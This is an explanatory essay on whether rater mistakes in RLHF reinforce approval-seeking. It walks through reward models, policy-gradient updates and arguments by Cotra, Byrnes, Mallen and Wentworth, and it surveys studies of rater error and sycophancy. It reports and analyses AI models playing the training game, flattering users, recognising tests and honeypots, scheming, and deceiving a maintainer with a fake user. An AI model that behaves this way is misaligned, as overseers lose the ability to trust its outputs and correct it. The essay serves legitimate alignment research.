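# Whether occasional rater errors during training reinforce approval-seeking

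## How does a rater's judgment change a model?

Companies train AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on ratings. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, compares answers the model has written, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Raters sometimes mistakenly prefer a pleasing but false answer to a true one, which makes similar false answers more likely. According to one argument in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, even a few such mistakes make a model more inclined to seek the raters' approval. Judging that argument requires knowing how a rating changes a model and what it leaves undetermined.

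### From predicting text to earning ratings

A language model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference further training makes, using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

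Developers call this further training post-training. The part that uses ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three standard steps. Developers first train the base model on good example answers so that it replies to questions. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and use the raters' preferences to train a reward model, another neural network that gives any answer a single score. They fit it so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters would choose one over the other. Finally, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

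Reward models are used because people don't have time to judge everything an agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players this way, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one demonstration, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours. For nearly all of that practice, the reward came from the reward model's prediction of what the person would have said.

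People still do this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers. But human preference is now only one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. For tasks such as mathematics, an automatic check can supply the reward without a rater. The mix of rewards affects how a model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI made several changes, including adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. Within days it began withdrawing the resulting model, which had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. The company's early view was that the changes together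 had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Whatever its source, the reward reaches the language model as a number, and the simplest rule for using that number is the policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer the model sampled, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives that answer. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The size of the change depends on a small step size α and on the difference between the reward *r* and a baseline *b*. An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

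A common baseline is the average reward of the other answers the model sampled for the same prompt. Lambert explains that subtracting such a baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. In practice, algorithms also restrain updates, regardless of whether the rating was correct. One popular method stops adjusting an answer's probability once it has changed by a set ratio, and many developers also penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point.

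### One episode

Suppose a user writes that she has the flu and plans to ask her doctor for antibiotics to recover sooner. Antibiotics won't help with the flu, because they act on bacteria and flu is caused by a virus. The model samples two answers. The first explains the mistake and suggests asking about antiviral drugs. The second calls the plan sensible and says antibiotics should shorten the illness. The rater prefers the second answer.

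*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) discusses two ordinary reasons why a rater might do this. The endorsement may feel more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and pick the answer that matches it.

In a simplified example, the rater's choice sets the reward directly, at 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other. The model can give only these two answers, and it currently gives the falsehood 20% of the time. Each answer's baseline is the other answer's reward, so if the rater mistakenly prefers the falsehood, its reward is 1 above its baseline and the correction's is 1 below. Both differences raise the probability of the falsehood. With a step size of 0.1, applied to the log-odds between the two answers, that probability rises from 20% to about 21.6%. Had the rater chosen correctly,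 it would have fallen to about 18.4%. The figures are invented, and a real update averages over many prompts, but the formula has no term for truth, so a mistaken rating moves the model exactly as far as a correct one.

The model also had to produce the falsehood before anyone could reward it. If both samples had been corrections with equal scores, neither would have beaten its baseline and nothing would have changed. At 20%, a pair of samples contains one answer of each kind about a third of the time. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar result for a whole training run, in which the change in how often a model agrees with a false belief scales with the product of its starting probabilities of agreeing and of correcting. A bad reward therefore has very little to amplify if the model almost never endorses the false belief at the start.

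The update directly changes the probability of particular tokens in a particular context. Simple versions of the algorithm give every token in an answer the same credit, so the encouraging first words, the sentence rhythm and the false medical claim all become somewhat more likely after this user's message. A single number doesn't identify which part of the answer pleased the rater.

The model's answers to other prompts change too, because the same parameters produce all of them. Which answers change, and by how much, depends on how the network has organized what it learned, and this cannot be determined from the formula alone. The formula also does not show why the model will give such answers in future. The model may have learned a wrong fact about antibiotics, picked up a habit of endorsing medical plans, or come to rely more on a prediction of what raters like. Any of these would make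 the rewarded tokens more likely, and experiments are needed to find out which of them training tends to produce.

### Three motivations behind the same answer

In some well-known cases in machine learning, a model behaved correctly for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. During training, nobody could have distinguished this from learning to seek the coin.

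For language models, the worry concerns motivations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, defines a motivation as something that favors whatever actions the model believes will lead to a particular result. Attributing a motivation to a model in this sense is a way to summarize and predict its behavior, and doesn't imply that anything inside the network looks like a desire. One model can have several motivations that dominate in different contexts.

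Three kinds of model matter for the argument about rater errors. A model with the *intended values* acts as its developers wanted, which here means answering truthfully and helpfully. An *approval-seeking* model chooses answers because it expects raters to like them. A *reward-seeking* model chooses answers because it expects them to receive high reward, whoever or whatever assigns it.

Definitions of reward-seeking differ slightly. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker aims for high reward on the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Højmark and colleagues count any model that acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, including one that pursues reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Sycophancy is a separate category because it is a behavior rather than a motive. A model could flatter users out of habit,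 with no expectation about raters.

The motivations lead to different answers to the antibiotics question. The table applies if the model has learned the medical facts and can predict how the rater and the reward model will respond.

| Motivation | Rater and reward model both favor the correction | Rater and reward model both favor the falsehood | Rater favors the correction, reward model favors the falsehood |
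|---|---|---|---|
| Intended values | Correction | Correction | Correction |
| Approval-seeking | Correction | Falsehood | Correction |
| Reward-seeking | Correction | Falsehood | Falsehood |

When the rater is right and the reward follows the rater, all three motivations predict the same answer and earn the same reward, so the update has no basis for favoring one of them. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, an essay on reward design, points out the same ambiguity in punishment, since a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Højmark and colleagues argue that because an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while a grader is watching, training against bad behavior may change only what the model believes its grader rewards.

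The motivations lead to different behavior when the reward differs from what the developers wanted, which is why rater errors matter so much to the argument that errors favor approval-seeking. But the behavior differs only if the model can predict that difference in reward.

### Random and systematic errors

A *random error*, which engineers also call label noise, is a mistaken rating that nothing in the question or the answers predicts. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the contractors typically responded within three to five seconds. People working at that pace will sometimes pick the wrong clip, however obvious the right one is. The team therefore fitted its reward model using an assumed, rather than measured, 10% chance that the human answers at random. Half of random picks land on the better clip, so this means a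 wrong choice about once in twenty comparisons, even on the easiest ones.

A *systematic error* recurs in recognizable cases, so a model can learn to predict it. In an experiment from the same research program, a robot was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators judged its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators could not judge depth from that angle, and they made the same mistake each time the hand was in that position. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has argued that human raters generally make errors of this kind. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes him describing these errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable".

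The antibiotics rating could be of either kind, and the single episode would look the same. If the rater pressed the wrong key, the error is random. It still raises the probability of the falsehood on that occasion, but it gives an approval-seeking model no cue to act on next time. If the rater believes that antibiotics cure flu, or tends to favor answers that side with the user, a model can learn to anticipate the preference. Such episodes are exploitable because a wrong answer predictably earns more reward than the right one. Agreement with the user is only one possible source of such patterns. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines bias from the rater's own state and argues that a reward model can absorb it and that later training can amplify it.

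### The rater's mistakes and the reward model's

In the example, the rater's choice set the reward directly. In the standard pipeline, the rater has usually finished before the language model starts learning. The mistaken comparison goes into a dataset with many other comparisons, the reward model learns from the whole set, and it then scores answers that no person reads. A single human judgment can therefore influence many episodes or have almost no effect on any.

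An error can therefore arise in two places. First, the rater may judge wrongly and the reward model may reproduce that judgment accurately. Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized version of this case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to match the raters' preferences exactly. Any tilt toward agreement in the reward can then come only from how raters judge comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

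Real reward models learn from limited data, so they can also go wrong when the raters were right. If the warmer answer was also the more accurate one in most of the comparisons, a reward model could learn to score warmth. It could then rank the antibiotics falsehood above the correction, even though every rater would have chosen the correction. The last column of the table shows this case, which is the only one there that distinguishes approval-seeking from reward-seeking.

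The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Paul Christiano's story about an extreme case of a faulty automatic scorer. OpenAI trained a model to produce text with positive sentiment, and the model learned to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject. It steered every prompt toward a description of one, which a human rater would be very unlikely to ask for.

The two kinds of mistake need different fixes. New comparisons of a model's current answers can reveal errors in the reward model, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. More comparisons from the same raters would not have helped with the robot hand, because the raters could not see that it was empty.

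## Why would a few rating mistakes favor approval-seeking?

The case for worrying about a handful of bad ratings starts from a comparison between two policies, or rules for choosing answers. One policy gives the true and helpful answer every time. The other gives whichever answer the raters will prefer. They agree whenever the raters judge correctly, so only the raters' mistakes can separate them. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

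1. Raters make some systematic errors, preferring a wrong answer to the right one in recognizable cases.
2. The reward reproduces those errors, which makes some training episodes exploitable.
3. The model can predict what raters will prefer in those episodes, even where it knows the right answer.
4. In an exploitable episode, approval-seeking therefore earns more than acting on the intended values. In every other episode the two earn the same.
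5. Training strengthens whatever inside the model leads to higher reward.
6. Training therefore favors approval-seeking over the intended values, however few the exploitable episodes are.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 episodes, 50 of them exploitable, and an answer earns 1 if the raters prefer it and 0 otherwise. A policy of always answering honestly earns 950, while a competent approval-seeker earns 1,000. Both give the same answers in the other 950 episodes, so those episodes don't offset the 50-point gap.

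Accurate ratings can't offset the mistaken ones if the approval-seeker predicts its raters perfectly. Honesty would sometimes have to score higher than approval-seeking, but such an approval-seeker gives the honest answer whenever that answer would score higher. Adding 10,000 episodes with flawless ratings raises the totals to 10,950 for honesty and 11,000 for approval-seeking, which leaves the gap at 50.

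A clumsy approval-seeker does worse, since it will sometimes tell a pleasing falsehood to a rater who knows better. Say it recognizes a fraction *p* of the exploitable episodes and mistakes a fraction *q* of the ordinary ones for exploitable. It beats the honest policy only if

$$50p + 950(1-q) > 950, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 19q.$$

An approval-seeking model that spots every exploitable episode still does worse than an honest one if it misjudges more than about 5% of the ordinary episodes. If only one episode in 1,000 is exploitable, that limit drops to about 0.1%, so a model has to know its raters better to benefit from their mistakes when those mistakes are rarer. A model can limit its losses by lying only when it thinks the rater is more likely than not to prefer the lie, but it then misses the exploitable episodes it is unsure about.

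Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, raised a version of this worry before a general audience in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, shared the view that training gives models an incentive to score well, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable. This behavior is consistent with a model that cares about its score. But the agent was deceiving someone to finish a task, and the case doesn't show that mistaken ratings taught it to.

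### What the model has to know about its raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument is mostly about prediction. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of difficulties that he thinks make advanced AI lethal, he argues that human raters err in regular ways, so anything that learns to predict their ratings perfectly has to learn the errors too. In the example above, the theory that raters prefer the truth predicts 950 of their 1,000 choices, while the theory that they prefer what they believe to be true predicts all of them. Yudkowsky stresses that this is a fact about the raters and would hold for any learning algorithm. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards people assign would kill those people. He thinks humanity is not on course to solve the problems on his list in time, but he doesn't claim that any of them is impossible to solve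 in principle.

Predicting the raters' errors is different from acting on the prediction. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a dialogue that discusses item 20, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth mostly defends the argument against Eli Tyre's doubts and notes that it is conditional. Item 20 describes what follows if an AI optimizes hard for ratings, and it would still be true if training on human labels happened to produce an AI that wanted the right things. So item 20 supports the claim that an accurate model of human ratings includes the mistakes, but it leaves open whether training makes a model pursue high ratings.

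Ajeya Cotra's version, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), requires the model to know much more. She imagines a company using human feedback to train a model called Alex on a very wide range of tasks, until Alex can do scientific research on its own. She expects that Alex will by then understand its training and its raters' psychology at least as well as an English major understands how a professor's politics affect grades. Alex can then "play the training game", her term for knowingly acting to look good to the trainers, even by going against their intent when that works better.

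Cotra describes several kinds of case where approval-seeking would get higher ratings. Raters may be wrong about a fact, or may regard a truth as a dangerous lie. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably have been rated higher for hiding this. Raters also underweight some harms, such as small chances of disaster, so Alex could improve the results they notice by reducing safety margins they don't notice. Office workers respond to their bosses' blind spots in much the same way, and Cotra doesn't regard white lies told during training as a catastrophe, but she worries about what the same strategy would lead to once people no longer control the model.

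This was a forecast in 2022, when Cotra judged that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had little awareness of its own situation. Four years later, Christiano told a Toronto audience that AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). That makes the assumption that models can form expectations about their raters much easier to accept than it was in 2022. It doesn't establish how accurate those expectations are, and the arithmetic above shows that accuracy matters when mistakes are rare.

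Steven Byrnes assumes less about the model in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). It needs to learn only which kinds of rule-breaking its trainers catch. He explicitly leaves open whether it is playing the training game, and allows that it might simply want to write a good scientific paper, though he expects it to end up wanting to impress the graders. Telling when one is being watched doesn't take much skill. Cotra credits most dogs with this ability, since they seem to understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking.

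### Why honesty can at best tie

If a development team corrected the ratings in all 50 exploitable episodes, both policies would earn 1,000. Cotra argues that an honest policy can do no better than this tie, and that it ties with playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which the model could realize that dishonesty would earn more. If even "a few such situations" remain, the best strategy for reward is to play the training game and watch for them. If the rewards were equal, training would not favor honesty. Cotra suspects that models would still tend toward the training game in that case, but she doesn't defend this.

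Wentworth reaches the same conclusion by imagining omniscient raters. With such raters, a model whose goal was for people to be happy would behave identically throughout training to one whose goal was ratings indicating that people are happy. Something other than reward, such as which goal is simpler, would have to determine which one the model learned, and the two goals could still lead to different behavior after training.

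Developers try to remove exploitable episodes. They can hire more careful raters, or build artificial situations that tempt the model to misbehave and penalize it when it does. Cotra expects such measures to work well on everyday faults, well enough that a company might feel it was acting responsibly by releasing the model. But she thinks the model would still have reason to look for exploits. More careful raters give it a reason to find the mistakes that careful people make, and artificial temptations give it a reason to work out which temptations are artificial. In an interview published on November 16, 2026, Christiano also treated better grading as a temporary help. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes him as saying that fixing cases where models game the reward and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach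 has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

According to Byrnes, punishing a model when it is caught does not offset the effect of rating mistakes. A penalty can teach a model either not to lie or not to get caught, and Byrnes argues that training supports the second lesson more consistently. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 episodes and its trainers catch it in 90. "Follow the rules" would have been the better policy in those 90 episodes and the worse one in the other 10. "Follow the rules unless you can get away with it" would have been the best policy in all 100, so Byrnes expects that motivation to win out over time.

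Byrnes applies the same reasoning to honeypots, which are fake opportunities for misbehavior that developers set up to catch it. He compares the model to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the prison unguarded, with a bus outside bound for a country that won't send him back, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants freedom as much as before. The analogy shows well how punishment can leave a motive unchanged, but it assumes the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him. Whether training creates such a want in a language model is an open question. Byrnes argues that it does, because the model was rewarded for breaking the rules in the cases where it wasn't caught.

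Byrnes thinks a learning algorithm's preference for simple patterns could decide between two patterns that earn equal reward, but can't overcome a difference in reward. On his view, "follow the rules" wouldn't win out over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" just by being simpler if the second earned more reward. He points out that game-playing systems can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. That example favors his argument, however, because blue ghosts are common and easy to see. An exception that covers one rating in a thousand and has no obvious cue would be harder to learn.

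### The highest-scoring policy and the one training finds

Comparing 950 with 1,000 ranks the policies by reward, but that doesn't mean training will produce the highest-ranked one. The argument's proponents differ in how strongly they claim that it will.

Alex Mallen tries to state this step carefully with the behavioral selection model, which represents training as a causal graph and supplied the definition of a motivation used earlier. In the main example, developers train an agent to write code, and the reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect both, and the resulting reward determines how much influence the motivation behind those actions will have in the finished model. To judge how strongly training selects for a motivation, we place it on the graph and ask whether pursuing it competently would increase that influence.

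If one of the tests is faulty, an agent that wants to write correct code will earn less reward than one that wants to pass tests. In Mallen's terms, flawed rewards make the intended motivations less than maximally fit. Approval-seeking also loses reward when the reward model makes its own mistakes. Suppose that in 10 of the 950 ordinary episodes, the reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one that raters would choose. The honest policy now earns 940, the approval-seeker 990 and a reward-seeker 1,000.

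Other kinds of model can reach 1,000 too. One is what Mallen calls a schemer, a model that has a different long-term goal and collects reward to keep its influence until it can achieve that goal. Another is a patchwork of narrow habits that together fit every reward in training. For example, a model that was honest except for 50 memorized exceptions would score as well as an approval-seeker. Mallen thinks patchworks are at a disadvantage when training keeps introducing new kinds of task, because a model can use knowledge of what earns reward right away, without first developing a new habit. But he finds it quite plausible that real training isn't varied enough for this to matter. The gap of 50 points is therefore a reason to doubt that the intended values will survive training unchanged, but a much weaker reason to expect approval-seeking in particular.

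Mallen also says the result depends on both reward and what the model was already disposed to do, which he compares to a prior in Bayesian statistics, the probability one assigns before seeing the evidence. He notes that many current models probably never discover some tricks that would have earned them more reward, because they never try them during training. Developers also test models before release and change the training of those that behave badly, a kind of selection that the reward totals don't include. Mallen therefore claims that there is pressure toward maximizing reward, but he expects real models to fall well short of that extreme.

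Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty might be an especially natural strategy for a neural network to learn, and that training might preserve it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She considers it "dangerous and brittle" to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a model that transforms science, yet weak enough to leave the model honest when dishonesty predictably earns more. That is a fair point about where a cautious developer should place the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that training does find the dishonest strategy. Her conclusion also depends on three assumptions she states at the start: the company races to build the most powerful model it can, this style of training is enough to build it, and the company takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopts the first and third to explore what would happen without further safety efforts,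 and says she isn't predicting them.

Byrnes acknowledges that reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible policy. His argument is mainly about future AI that learns similarly to the human brain, and he extends it to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning. In 2025 he wrote that pretraining still mattered more. He added that RLHF works partly because developers keep its updates small, which limits how far a model can exploit a flawed reward.

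Wentworth gives the most explicit reason to think that a model will end up with the higher-scoring motivation. He distinguishes having a concept from aiming at it. A capable model will probably form a concept of human happiness by learning about the world, without any ratings. It will also form a concept of the process that produces its ratings, and it could come to plan toward either one. Wentworth expects it to plan toward the rating process because training rewards that "in any cases where the two differ during training".

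Tyre doubted that this pressure would eliminate every other motive. He suggested that because ratings reward a mixture of looking good and being good, the model should come to value being good to some extent. He also thought that the order of learning might matter. Early in training, a model has no detailed picture of how its ratings are produced, and it can learn to avoid harming people from individual rewards more easily than it can learn to maximize the output of a rating process. By the time it understood its raters, the model might already care about people. It would then have a reason to give raters what they wanted during training, so that training wouldn't change those values.

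Tyre described this last possibility as bizarre. Two years later, Mallen could cite something similar in a real system. In certain contexts, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus schemed on behalf of values related to animal welfare. Such a model gets the same reward as an approval-seeker but has a different goal.

Tyre saw a problem with his own optimistic account. The model has to generalize from penalties for particular kinds of violence to a broad rule against violating people's bodily autonomy, or it will treat any method that nobody penalized as permitted. But it must not generalize further and conclude that only actions its raters would mark down are bad. He could not identify anything that would make it stop at the right point.

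Wentworth answered the idea about early values by distinguishing urges from planning. He thought training may well give a model some fixed urges that favor people, much as evolution gave them to humans. But in his rough account, a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it chooses actions by searching for plans that achieve some concept, and long training should leave AI with a weaker mixture of urges than humans have. He allowed that this depends on how AI develops, and that the leftover urges could be substantial if a model becomes dangerously capable after training, for example because someone finds a better way to prompt it. Tyre was only partly persuaded, because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already seemed fairly general to him, and he guessed that it worked more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb than like a planner.

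Tyre also expected training to penalize the worst behavior directly. Developers could simulate an opportunity to lock the raters into suits that force them to press the thumbs-up button, and give a very low reward to a model that takes it. Wentworth replied that a model that recognized the simulation would decline because the real raters were outside it and would mark the model down. Training would then reinforce that reasoning, which would lead the model to lock up the raters when the opportunity is real. His reply holds if the model recognizes the simulation and already cares about ratings. If the model still has the simpler aversion to harming people that Tyre described, the episode would reinforce that aversion as well.

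### Does one mistake suffice?

One exploitable episode is enough to rank the approval-seeking policy above the other, by 1,000 points to 999. Cotra comes closest to relying on this when she says that a few such situations would make playing the training game the best strategy, provided the model can notice them. But a difference of one point in a thousand may be too small to shape a real model, and finding out how quickly training acts on such differences would take experiments.

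Wentworth is more concerned with the size of the mistakes. When Tyre asked him why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, Wentworth agreed that it needn't be if it is approximately right everywhere. He thinks human ratings fall far short of that condition, and that everyday life already shows this. His example is a day at a theme park where he spends 95% of his time standing in line, but the lines make up perhaps 30% of what he remembers. If he rated the day that evening, he would rate it much better than it was. An AI that worked hard to raise such ratings would create memorable moments and largely neglect the hours between them. On this view, a few small mistakes matter less than a few areas where people's ratings have little to do with what they want.

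Byrnes sets the lowest threshold, and his critics have focused on it. He argues that because no overseer catches every violation, training always reinforces getting away with things to some degree. One commenter asked whether the same reasoning would rule out any imperfect reward. Byrnes puts some hope in rewards that depend on what happens inside the model as well as on its visible behavior, but a model could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learns to fake good conduct. Byrnes replied that the argument does apply to some rewards of that kind, and that he hadn't yet worked out whether or how it fails for others.

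Byrnes had dismissed the idea of using AI assistants to help monitor a model in training, arguing that they would miss some violations. Another commenter answered that the assistants need only be good enough that the model "cannot systematically exploit them", which is a high standard but well short of perfection. Byrnes replied by comparing the problem to a child who enjoys climbing trees and decides he would like to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child off rockets, he said, but preventing the wish would mean following him around to make sure he never enjoyed being high up.

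The numbered argument depends on episodes that a model can exploit, so, given the commenter's distinction, it doesn't apply to scattered mistakes that the model can't anticipate. Byrnes's comparison suggests that a few minor successes might be enough to create a general preference for evading oversight. Children do generalize this way, but the comparison alone gives no reason to expect that language models do, and it would take experiments to find out.

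### What the argument takes for granted

The arithmetic is sound, so the argument stands or falls with a set of claims about real raters and real models:

- Raters' mistakes recur in patterns that a model can detect.
- The reward model, where developers use one, passes those patterns on.
- The model sometimes produces the pleasing falsehood during training.
- The model predicts the mistakes accurately enough that its gains in exploitable episodes exceed its losses from misjudging ordinary ones.
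- A rewarded mistake strengthens a general tendency to seek approval. It might instead teach a false fact or a narrow habit, or convince the model that the falsehood was what its developers wanted.
- There are enough such episodes, and training acts on them strongly enough, to overcome the dispositions that the model brings from pretraining and from other parts of its training.
- Developers' other checks don't reverse the effect. A company that tests for flattery and retrains the models that fail is also selecting among motivations, though it may end up selecting for models that recognize the test.
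- Whatever the model learns from these episodes carries over to situations unlike those in training, including ones in which no rater is present.

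## How often do raters reward wrong answers, and in which direction?

Published figures on rater error range from nearly zero to more than 60%, mostly because studies measure different things. Some count how often raters disagree with each other. Others compare ratings with an answer key or experts' judgments, and a few ask raters to choose between a truth and a known falsehood. Whether rater errors reinforce approval-seeking depends on how often raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and whether they do so in cases a model could recognize.

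### Disagreement and error

For HH-RLHF, a widely studied preference dataset from Anthropic, crowd workers picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Researchers agreed with the workers' choices 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 new participants judged pairs of answers and matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

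The 37% is how often two raters disagree, not how often they are wrong. If every pair has one better answer, exactly one rater is wrong in each disagreement, so the average error rate is at least 18.5%. It could be as high as 81.5% if both raters were also wrong on every pair where they agreed. If they erred equally often and independently, it would be about 24.5%. But raters can share a misconception, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that shared working conditions can bias them in the same direction, which agreement checks would miss. Many pairs also have no better answer, so raters can disagree without either being mistaken, as when one wants a short reply and the other wants a thorough one.

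Wu also tested how firmly raters hold their choices. After participants picked an answer, Wu sometimes showed them the other answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of 200 such swaps. One had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, praised that answer as specific and accurate. The experiment suggests that many choices rested on weak preferences that a task's wording or layout could easily change, but it doesn't measure how many of the original choices were wrong.

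### Truth against a pleasing falsehood

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the kind of choice the rater faced in the antibiotics example. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a correction without an explanation, a correction with one, and a convincing answer that agreed with the user. For each misconception, five crowd workers without internet access chose between the explained correction and the convincing false answer. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize.

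The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored the agreeable falsehood above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. These falsehoods were unusually persuasive because the team generated 4,096 agreeable answers for each misconception and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. The figures therefore show what raters might face from a capable model that had learned to please them, and probably overstate the error rate on ordinary answers.

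People often misjudge difficult material even without such selection. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Before any RLHF, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, while guessing between the two options would have been wrong half the time. Experienced Python programmers with ten minutes to check a program were wrong 31% of the time. These error rates include both right answers that people rejected and wrong ones they approved.

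### Whether people reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons for 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers. The analysis couldn't separate flattery from justified agreement, and an answer should usually agree with a user who is right.

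Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The two answers were most often equally agreeable.

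Much of this preference appeared where the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF workers by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task influences which answers people prefer. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts and choose the reply they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may have thought more about questions of value when judging.

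The common claim that human raters prefer flattery is too broad, but the argument depends only on recognizable cases in which the wrong answer wins. A user defending a bad moral claim in a Chatbot Arena conversation seems to be one such case. Correct ratings can also cause trouble. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

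### What reward models and AI judges pick up

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small open-source reward model trained on HH-RLHF with an earlier version that hadn't been. They used GPT-4 to tag the texts for 19 features and estimated how much each feature changed the score, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the earlier version but raised it by 2.09 in the trained one. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points in the earlier version and 0.81 in the trained one. The preference data had mostly taught the reward model what its designers wanted, but the model still rewarded eloquence. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone also made the scores more likely to conflict with the human choice.

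After training, the reward model still scored the human-rejected text higher in 26% of pairs. This figure isn't an error rate, because some of the human labels were probably wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as people did both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs that it ranked the opposite way both times. If some labels in that second group were mistakes, the reward model was better for not having learned them. But GPT-4 and the reward model could also make the same mistakes, and the comparison can't rule that out.

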